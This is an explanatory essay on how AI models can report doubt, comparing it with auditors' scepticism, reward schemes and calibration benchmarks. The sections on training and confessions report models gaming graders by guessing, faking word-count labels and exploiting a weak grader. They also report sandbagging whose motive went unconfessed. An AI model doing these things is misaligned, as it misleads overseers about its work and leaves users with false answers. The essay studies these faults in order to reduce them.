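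Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging which answers were right. People ranked the right answer higher 54 per cent of the time with a long explanation and 57 per cent of the time with a bare sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The difference is not meaningful. An assistant that adds three paragraphs of background to a doubtful claim may therefore weaken its own warning.

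Readers were least confident after "I am not sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is a simulation, since nobody used an assistant that matched its words to its confidence throughout.

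Even in the matched subset, people's own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. The questions were too hard for most participants, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. This is the strongest reason for a flag to include what would settle the doubt.

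More detail about where the doubt lies doesn't always make readers more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw a single uncertainty score, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the words the model was less sure of.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty. The increase didn't differ significantly between the AI's right and wrong answers. People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI no more than usual but were less likely to open its links or search the web. None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

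The displays differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the doubt, so the level of detail may not be the cause. The shading may have misled people because it marks words the model might have replaced with others, and a false statement can consist entirely of words the model was unlikely to replace. Other experiments have found the opposite effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite one in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

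Evidence seems to help more than descriptions of doubt. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two source documents on the same screen. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. People used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly.

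Participants used the documents most. In this experiment 64 per cent of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside pages, between 10 and 28 per cent clicked. The comparison favours the new design, because the researchers had told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable and had set up the task to make them judge the AI. Still, an assistant can easily quote the sentence from the tax rule next to its claim about the van instead of only linking to the page.

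Explanations partly replaced this reading. Among people who got no explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that got one. Skipping documents saves time if the explanation is accurate, but it also keeps the reader from noticing when it isn't.

In the largest recent experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most saw it with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, or sources with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. These additions only slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

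People in the interviews had said they would forgive a wrong answer if it came with low confidence, but the experiment found no lasting benefit of that kind. This is some evidence against the view that honest doubt earns trust. However, the experiment measured opinions after a single answer, and a reputation for honest warnings would take many answers to build.

### Numbers or words

The argument for expressing doubt in words is that people already do so. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI told models to prefer phrases such as "I'm not sure" to percentages. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) presents hedges as a practical way for models to express confidence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Yeh, Dong and colleagues add that people reason poorly with numerical probabilities.

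Yeh and colleagues also describe the main weakness of words, which is that readers take the same phrase to mean different probabilities. Suppose an assistant tells two business owners that a tax deduction is "probably" allowed, and each would ring an accountant if they thought the chance of error was above 20 per cent. One takes "probably" to mean 90 per cent and doesn't ring, while the other takes it to mean 65 per cent and does. If the assistant had said 85 per cent, neither would have rung.

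One remedy is a fixed vocabulary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases using a 2022 review that averaged how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But an average doesn't show how much readers disagree. Yeh and colleagues therefore record both the typical reading of a phrase and how closely the readings agree. Their system corrects the typical reading but keeps the original answer's level of agreement, so it may replace one ambiguous phrase with another. AI models produced the ratings for their list of phrases, so the list still needs testing on people.

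Numbers can mislead too, if readers don't know what they measure. In one example from *Show me the evidence*, the AI judged a claim about windmills to be false "with 31% certainty". Most people would take this to mean that the claim was probably true. But the researchers calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divided its probability between "true" and "false". If certainty were 1 minus the entropy in bits, 31 per cent would mean the model gave "false" a probability of about 82 per cent.

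Numbers can also be more precise than the knowledge behind them. The small model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to weigh costs generated a made-up accuracy figure when nobody gave it one. A user couldn't tell such a figure from a measured one, while "I'm fairly sure" at least sounds approximate.

Most of the eight people interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, although some found them vague unless it was explained how the system had calculated them. Many thought "high confidence" was enough for simple questions. The preference for numbers is reasonable if the developer has measured how often similar answers are wrong. The assistant can then say what the number means, as in "about 15 in 100 of my answers on this kind of tax question turn out to be wrong". Without such a measurement, it is better to use ordinary words and give the reason for the doubt, as in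 "I'm not sure the van qualifies, because the rule I found is from 2023. The tax office's current page would settle it."

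## Training a model to report doubt

An assistant cannot word a doubt well if its training has taught it to leave the doubt out. Audit firms have a similar problem. Auditing standards require scepticism, but junior auditors also care how their supervisors will rate them for it.

### When a sound doubt finds nothing

Suppose a junior auditor at the furniture workshop sees a December date on the hotel's invoice and a January date on the delivery note. The junior spends a day checking with the haulage firm, which irritates the owner and takes the audit over budget. The furniture had arrived in December, and the workshop had misdated its note. The junior was right to check, given what they knew. If the supervisor rates the junior lower than a colleague whose identical check exposed a false sale, the rating shows an outcome effect, which means judging a decision by its result rather than by what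 was known when it was made.

In an experiment reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators rewarded audit staff whose appropriate investigation uncovered a misstatement, but marked down staff whose equally appropriate investigation found an innocent explanation. According to Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, evaluators gave the lower rating even when they had approved the investigation.

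One possible cause is the budget, because extra checks take time and firms rate staff partly on keeping to the planned hours. In a follow-up with the same main title, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) tested whether stating in the budget file that sceptical work had caused the overrun would help. They reproduced the original effect in three studies, but the explanation did not reduce it.

Other researchers dispute that this is a penalty. In a conference paper, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues describe two experiments with practising auditors that separated the effects of the investigation, its result and the budget overrun. Staff who found a misstatement again got higher ratings, but the researchers concluded that supervisors reward staff for finding a misstatement and do not penalise those who find none.

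If junior auditors earn a bonus when an investigation finds something and face no penalty when it doesn't, they have no reason to avoid investigating. Suppose instead that an investigation adds 5 points to a junior's rating if it finds something and takes away 1 if it doesn't. If one investigation in ten finds something, ten investigations earn 5 − 9 = −4 points, and a junior who cared only about ratings would stop investigating. Finds are rare in practice. In one experiment with experienced auditors, described below, 26 per cent had never detected a material misstatement.

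Supervisors outside auditing make similar judgments. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches cut their ratings sharply after narrow losses, and the bias was worse when their objective measures of performance were less complete.

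### One reward or many

An audit firm could reward sound investigations that find nothing. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2021) tested this in three experiments and found that a single reward can backfire.

The first experiment used 112 auditors with three to five years' experience. They read a scenario in which they had questioned a client's depreciation figures earlier in the audit, gone over budget, annoyed the client and found no error. Half then learned that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations". The rest got "met expectations", which auditors do not regard as a reward. All the auditors then reviewed a sports-goods business whose sales had supposedly grown by 9 per cent while measures such as its number of customers had fallen by 1, 21 or 41 per cent.

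An earlier version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* reports that, among auditors without a reward, 35 per cent wanted more work when the conflict was mild and 70 per cent when it was severe. Auditors with a reward responded about equally to mild and severe conflicts, and only 44 per cent wanted more work on the severe ones. Of these auditors, 53 per cent planned to tell their manager about a severe conflict, compared with 79 per cent of those without a reward. They had noticed the conflict, so the reward seems to have weakened the link between doubting and acting that Nelson's model describes.

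The evidence for these differences is limited. Each group had only about 18 auditors, so the gap between 70 and 44 per cent is about five people. Across all levels of severity, the two halves did not differ in how often they asked for more work.

The researchers think the auditors saw the reward as luck. In NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), Brazel says the auditors decided to "quit while they were ahead". A second experiment, with 36 auditors and 52 graduate students in accounting, supports this. The auditors reacted as before, but students who got the reward followed up more red flags. Brazel infers that auditors learn at work not to expect such rewards.

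In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported sound investigations, whatever they found. These students identified and investigated more red flags than the other half. The evidence that consistency helps therefore comes from students, who had less to unlearn than working auditors.

NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* summarises a survey of 127 audit supervisors. Those who had been rewarded for their own scepticism were more willing to reward it in juniors, which suggests that the habit of rewarding scepticism passes down through a firm.

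Changing how supervisors rate the work may be easier than changing a firm's culture. In *A Matter of Perspective*, Brown and Millar (2023) prompted supervisors to take the staff member's perspective before rating the work. Those supervisors were equally likely to rate sound scepticism "above expectations" whether or not it had found a misstatement. Unlike the note in the budget file, which explained the cost of the work, this exercise drew attention to what the staff member knew when deciding to do it.

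### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Scores can influence an AI model during training much as the prospect of promotion can influence an auditor. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The grader often gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model graded this way should never abstain. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 700 if it admits what it doesn't know and about 730 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 270 false statements.

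This resembles the outcome effect, because a lucky guess scores as well as an answer the model knows. The incentive is worse for a model, because this grader never rewards doubt, while a supervisor may reward an auditor whose doubt uncovers an error.

The errors start before any reinforcement learning or grading, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know, but grading answers only as right or wrong teaches it to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

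Public tests add to the pressure, since developers use them to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and the grading instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a target *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a 75 per cent target, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.)

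| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, no deduction | Average score for answering, 3-point deduction | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

At 60 per cent confidence, a model that answers gains 1 point six times in ten and loses 3 points four times in ten, an average of −0.6, so it does better to abstain. In the example of 1,000 questions, the guessing model now scores about −80 and the honest one still scores 700.

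Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 4 points less, which gives a confidence threshold of 75 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the rule for interrupting a user also gives a threshold of 75 per cent when a mistake is four times as bad as a question.

The instructions have to state the deduction for a wrong answer because the right amount of caution depends on its size. A bold model would score better under a small deduction and a cautious one under a large deduction, so a hidden deduction would reward whichever model happened to suit it. If each question states the deduction, a single model can learn to adjust its caution to it.

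Kalai and colleagues accept that their scheme treats all errors alike. A model that loses 3 points for giving the wrong dose of fever syrup also loses 3 for getting the drug's launch date wrong. A developer could apply materiality by setting a 50 per cent target for trivia, with a 1-point deduction for a mistake, and a 90 per cent target for doses, with a 9-point deduction. The researchers consider it impractical to match deductions to real harm, which varies from user to user, but even a rough division by subject would help.

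### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that can only answer or abstain can't tell the user that an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right. The workshop's owner might want such an answer about the van, with its probability stated. A developer can train a model to report that probability honestly by using a proper scoring rule, which scores stated probabilities so that honest reporting gives the best expected score.

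Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built such a rule into a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then receives:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome is the Brier score, which ConfidenceBench used to compare models. The table shows the reward a model receives for answers that are right 60 per cent of the time.

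| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

Honest reporting gives the highest average reward. If *p* is the true chance of being right and *q* is the stated confidence, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The subtracted term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, which leaves a reward of *p*². Because *p*² is larger for answers more likely to be right, the reward also favours choosing the best answer the model can find.

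The point for a right answer is essential because a model rewarded only for calibration could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods allowed this. Under RLCR, the trick earns 0, and an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average.

Some proper scoring rules would reopen the loophole. The logarithmic rule, for example, puts no limit on the penalty for confident errors. If it replaced the squared gap, an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

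The outcome effect remains in any single case under RLCR. If the answer is right, the honest model scores 0.84 and a model that claimed certainty scores 1. The honest model loses 0.16 for a sound doubt, like the junior whose check found nothing. If the answer is wrong, the honest model scores −0.36 and the certain one scores −1. Over ten such answers, six right and four wrong, the honest model scores 3.6 in total and the certain one scores 2.

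An audit firm could in theory set its bonuses and penalties in the same way, so that the bonuses for finding problems made up for the penalties for searches that found nothing. But a junior auditor might wait years to find a problem and could lose a promotion in the meantime. A model gives thousands of answers in training, all scored by the same rule. It therefore gets the consistency that helped the accounting students, even though the reward for any one answer still depends on luck.

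OpenAI's 2025 ranking of outcomes similarly placed a hedged right answer below a confident right one. A trainer who turned that ranking into points would score some answers lower for expressing justified doubt. Whether the model still learned to be honest would depend on how many points it lost for a confident wrong answer.

### What calibration rewards have achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

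| | Before training | Right-or-wrong rewards | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration gap, similar questions | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration gap, unfamiliar questions | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |

After training with right-or-wrong rewards, the model was right 63 per cent of the time and its confidence was off by 37 points. A model with the same accuracy would be off by the same amount if it reported complete certainty in every answer. The trained model's confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly closed the gap between confidence and accuracy, while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

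Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence helped far less, shrinking the gap on similar questions only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis. An instruction to be sceptical seems to be a weak substitute for a reward, as one would expect from the auditing experiments.

But a gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions could still mislead a user badly. When the RLCR model answered the same question repeatedly, it also sometimes stated high confidence in several incompatible answers.

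Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reported that RLCR can reduce accuracy more than the first results suggested. They trained several models on mathematics, comparing RLCR with right-or-wrong rewards. RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics from 56.9 to 54.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5 to 52.1 per cent for a Llama model.

Their own method has the model report its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. The model loses points for any difference between the two figures when its answer is right, and for reporting confidence in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen and more than half of it for Llama. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced Qwen's calibration gap from 20 points under RLCR to 16.

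But the formula's extra deductions fall more heavily on high confidence. As a side effect, a model now gets the most reward by stating slightly less confidence than it has. For illustration, if both deductions had a weight of 1, the best report for a true 60 per cent chance would be about 48 per cent. This builds presumptive doubt into the reward, which can help a model that starts out overconfident but would worsen the underconfidence of a model such as Claude Opus 4.6.

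In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. They converted this variation into a probability of error, using other answers that they had marked right or wrong. They then rewarded the model for stating a figure close to that probability. The reward no longer depends on whether a single answer is right, so the model can receive the full reward for well-founded doubt even if its answer is correct.

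On questions like those in training, the calibration gap was 7.2 points, compared with 15.7 for a reward based on the squared gap alone. On unfamiliar mathematics questions, it was 3.2 points, compared with 33.3. The researchers fixed the answers in advance and rewarded only the confidence, so this was not a full test of RLCR. Like any estimate based on repeated answers, the method can also make a model look certain when it repeats the same mistake every time.

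All three studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Training a model to report its confidence also does not teach it what to do with that figure. Fine-tuning on worked examples can teach it when to hand a decision to a person, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found, but only if it starts with a good estimate.

### A second report that is rewarded only for honesty

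The reward for an assistant's answer usually combines accuracy with helpfulness, style and safety, so a model can score higher by concealing a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately.

After the model answers, it receives a message requesting a "confession". The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgments. Another model grades this report only for honesty. The report does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

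In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the counts right, which could fool a grader that counted badly. In its confession, the model said it had not met the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not just of failures. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have left about 9 per cent of its failures unconfessed.

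Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that cheats on a task still has reason to confess honestly, because telling the truth is usually easier than lying. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing, while a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader. The model then gets more reward on average by using the trick. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead point to the trick, which a grader can easily check. If the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing honestly.

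OpenAI tested this idea by training both the answers and the confessions with a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so its answers seemed to improve while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, until they reported nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence for the argument when a fault can be checked, such as a wrong word count, but weaker evidence when the model reports a vague doubt about a tax rule, which a grader can't confirm by pointing to a sentence.

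In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confessions became more explicit in most tests but seemed to get worse in one that looked for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a condition in the test.

More basically, a model can't report an error it does not recognise. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. If asked for a confession in Epoch's experiments, Claude Fable 5 might well have disclosed its repeated training runs, because it had recognised the problem. GPT-6 Astra had mistaken the effect of its own faulty setting for a discovery, so it would probably have reported no error.

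The format also limits a confession to the instructions and uncertainties the model was asked to list. Barak and colleagues write that a model might confess honestly "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". An auditor who relied entirely on a questionnaire for managers would have the same problem.

Confessions also go to whoever requests them, which in these experiments was the developer, so the workshop's owner would still see only the original answer about the van. A developer would have to show the owner the relevant part of the confession as a flag, and make sure this did not give the model a new reason to leave things out.

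### When hedging becomes a shortcut

Rewarding a model for admitting doubt can teach it to express doubt about everything. If graders gave a small bonus for any caveat, a model could earn it by adding "please verify this" to every answer, without identifying which answers were weak.

A proper scoring rule discourages this. Suppose half of a model's answers each have a 90 per cent chance of being right and the other half 30 per cent, so 60 per cent are right overall. Under RLCR's rule, a model that reports these chances accurately scores 0.45 on average. A model that reports 60 per cent every time is still perfectly calibrated but scores only 0.36, and one that always reports certainty scores 0.20. The rule therefore rewards a model for reporting confidence that is accurate on average, and rewards it more for identifying which answers are doubtful.

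The abstention rule gives less protection. A model that answers "I don't know" because its confidence is below 75 per cent scores 0, whether its chance of being right was 74 per cent or 4 per cent. A model that underestimates its knowledge may therefore keep abstaining on questions it could answer, and it will seldom get the feedback that would correct it.

Barak and colleagues found little sign in their tests that confession training leads to over-reporting, although the grader rewards full coverage of uncertainties, which could encourage it. When the model had behaved well, it mostly either said so correctly in its confession or did not mention the misconduct in question.

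All of these rules need a grader that can tell whether an answer is right or a report is honest. Many requests, such as one for advice on a business plan, have no answer key, so developers often train on the preferences of people or other models that compare two answers. A rater who can't check the tax rule sees two answers about the van, one with a warning, and may take the warning for a lack of knowledge. If raters chose the one without a warning two times in three, training would teach the model to drop the warning, however sound it was. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better judges, which suggests that style could easily sway raters too.

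Showing raters the correct answer would help them spot confident errors, but it could bring back the outcome effect. A rater who knows that the van qualifies may see the warning as clutter, even if the assistant had found only an old version of the rule. Brown and Millar's work with audit supervisors suggests a remedy. Raters could see the evidence the assistant had and judge whether a warning was reasonable before learning whether the answer was right. None of these studies tested this on people who rate AI answers. A developer could also count how many flagged claims turn out wrong over several hundred answers, so that luck in any one answer matters less.

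## Testing whether the reported doubts are right

A developer who has trained an assistant to flag its doubts still has to find out whether it flags the answers that deserve doubt. For decades auditors have issued one kind of warning that anyone can compare with later events. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can keep trading, usually over the next year or so, has to say so in the audit report. Accountants call this warning a going-concern opinion, because accounts normally assume that the company is a "going concern" that will stay in business.

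### How often the warnings came true

Auditors miss many bankruptcies. Ryu and Clifton, in *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting*, refer to many studies in which more than half of bankrupt US companies had received a clean opinion a year earlier. *To be or not to be* examined 2,547 Swedish companies that went bankrupt in 2010 and found that auditors seldom issued a warning. Warnings were more likely where the audit fee was higher or the auditor came from a Big Four firm. Every company in the sample failed, so the study can't show whether the auditors who warned more often were better at predicting failure or just more willing to warn.

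Auditors also warn about many companies that survive. *There's No Place Like Home* cites US studies from 1990 and 1995 in which only 10 per cent of the companies that auditors warned about filed for bankruptcy within a year, and calls this a 90 per cent error rate.

The warnings were quite informative despite that figure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies fail in a year, and auditors warned about half of them. If those 50 companies are 10 per cent of all the warned companies, auditors warned about 500 companies, and 450 of those survived. The 450 are 90 per cent of the warned companies but only 4.5 per cent of the 9,900 survivors. A warned company had a 10 per cent chance of failing, compared with about 0.5 per cent for a company without a warning.

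A company's survival doesn't prove that the auditor's warning was wrong, because the auditor reported a serious doubt and did not predict failure. If an auditor correctly judges that 100 companies each have a one in ten chance of failing, and warns about all of them, about 90 will still survive. Counting those 90 warnings as mistakes would be an example of the outcome effect. Some companies also survive because of the warning, for instance if it persuades the owners to put in more money.

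Bankruptcy is also a narrow measure of failure. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* followed up 1,785 US companies with warnings for 2018 and found that 310 had gone private, closed or stopped reporting, and filed no audit opinion for 2019. Of those 310, 82 had ended or lost their registration with the SEC.

### Warnings that cause the failure

A warning can also help cause a company to fail. If the auditor reports doubt that the workshop will survive, the bank may call in its loan and the timber supplier may demand cash. In 2010 the accounting researchers Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams reported that US companies' share prices fell when they disclosed a first warning. Prices fell further if the warning mentioned trouble raising money or put the company in breach of a loan agreement. These findings show how a warning could do harm, but not how many companies failed because of one.

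That number is hard to estimate because auditors warn about the weakest companies, which would fail more often anyway. Comparing companies with similar published figures doesn't fully solve the problem, since the auditor may know about problems that aren't in the figures. David Citron and Richard Taffler found no sign that warnings caused failures among British companies, but a 2003 study of Belgian companies by Ann Vanstraelen did. In 2016, Joseph Gerakos and colleagues tried to separate what US auditors knew from what their warnings caused, and estimated that a warning raised the chance of bankruptcy by less than one percentage point on average. The effect is probably real but too small to explain most failures of warned companies.

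Warnings can themselves cause or prevent failures, which distorts the auditor's record. Suppose 10 of 100 warned companies would have failed without a warning. If the warnings cause two others to fail, 12 fail and the auditor looks more accurate. If they instead save two of the ten, eight fail and the auditor looks less accurate, even though the warnings helped.

Flags on an assistant's answers have the second problem more than the first. Telling the workshop's owner that the tax rule may be out of date doesn't change the rule, but it may lead the owner to look it up and avoid a wrong claim. A developer who counted only the claims that ended badly would undercount the errors the assistant had flagged correctly. It is better to check each answer as the assistant wrote it, whatever the user did next.

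### Catches, misses and false alarms

Two assistants give the same 1,000 answers, 80 of which contain an error that matters. Assistant A flags 150 answers, including 60 of the 80 with errors. Assistant B flags 600, including 78 of the 80.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 (75%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Errors missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 522 |
| Share of sound answers flagged | 9.8% | 56.7% |
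| Share of flags that were right | 40% | 13% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 2.4% | 0.5% |

Which assistant is better depends on how long a missed error takes to repair. Suppose the user spends one minute checking each flag and *w* minutes repairing each error that the assistant missed. The user then spends 150 + 20*w* minutes with assistant A and 600 + 2*w* with B. The totals are equal when *w* is 25. If a missed error takes 10 minutes to repair, the user spends 350 minutes with A and 620 with B. If it takes an hour, the user spends 1,350 minutes with A and 720 with B.

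Neither assistant's flags are worth using when missed errors are very quick or very slow to repair. If a missed error takes less than 2.5 minutes to repair, the user would do better with no flags. If it takes more than 200 minutes, checking all 1,000 answers takes less time than relying on B.

These sums assume that the user checks every flag, which is optimistic for B. If the user gets tired and checks only a third of B's flags, chosen at random, the checks prevent 26 errors and 54 get through. The total is 200 + 54*w* minutes, which is worse than A whatever the stakes.

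Filling in the table also requires checking the unflagged answers, because a wrong answer about a van, unlike a bankruptcy, may never come to light. A tester who checked a random tenth (40) of the answers that B left unflagged would most likely find no errors. But that result is also consistent with an error rate of about 7 per cent, which would mean 28 missed errors instead of two. A tester therefore needs a large sample to show that an assistant's unflagged answers are reliable.

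### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers test stated confidence more often than they test flags. Their usual measures include the Brier score and calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. They also measure accuracy at a given rate of abstention, which is how often the model is right on the questions it still answers after declining those it is least sure about.

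The table applies all three measures to invented models that each get 800 of 1,000 answers right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy after declining 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 80% |
| 99% on right answers, 98% on wrong ones | 20 points | 0.192 | 100% |
| 95% on 700 answers, 45% on the other 300 | 0 | 0.108 | 95% |

The model that reports 99 per cent for right answers and 98 per cent for wrong ones separates the two perfectly, yet it has the worst calibration error and Brier score of the three. A developer could correct its figures with a simple conversion, but no conversion would make the first model's constant 80 per cent show which answers are wrong. Accuracy after abstention detects whether a model separates right answers from wrong ones but ignores the figures themselves, so it would not reveal that every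 answer marked "98 per cent" is wrong.

Calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If the tester put every answer above 95 per cent confidence into one group, the second model's calibration error would be 19 points instead of 20, and the tester couldn't see that all its 98 per cent answers were wrong. None of the three measures accounts for materiality, so a tester has to weight the errors or score high-stakes questions separately.

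### Benchmarks of abstention and factual reliability

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model declines questions that have no proper answer. These questions may leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, have several possible readings, or concern matters that are unknown, subjective or likely to have changed since the model's training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7 per cent were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would make the right choice less than half the time.

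Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average. *EARS* (2026) summarises the results as showing that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that larger models and better reasoners were not consistently better on unanswerable questions. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and explain what was missing matched or beat much larger ones. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's general ability to make it abstain well, and probably have to train it to do so.

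More recent models have been tested on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Models gain a point for a right answer, lose a point for a wrong one and get nothing for declining to answer, which gives a net score between −100 and 100. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three leading models scored above zero, with a top score of 4.8. At the start of November 2026, the company's page on the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), showed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The questions changed in October, but models averaged only 2 points lower on the new set, so most of the rise reflects better models.

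Models can reach nearly the same net score with very different error rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43 on the earlier question set. Argon answered 50 per cent of questions correctly and Astra 63 per cent. On the questions they did not get right, Argon gave a wrong answer 15 per cent of the time and Astra 51 per cent. In 100 questions, Argon would therefore be wrong about 8 times and Astra about 19. Someone who wants a quick answer to trivia may prefer Astra. But if a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

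Artificial Analysis calls the 15 and 51 per cent figures hallucination rates. The rate leaves out right answers, so it can mislead about how many errors a user will see. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent. Another that gets 50 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of 10 per cent, though both gave five wrong answers.

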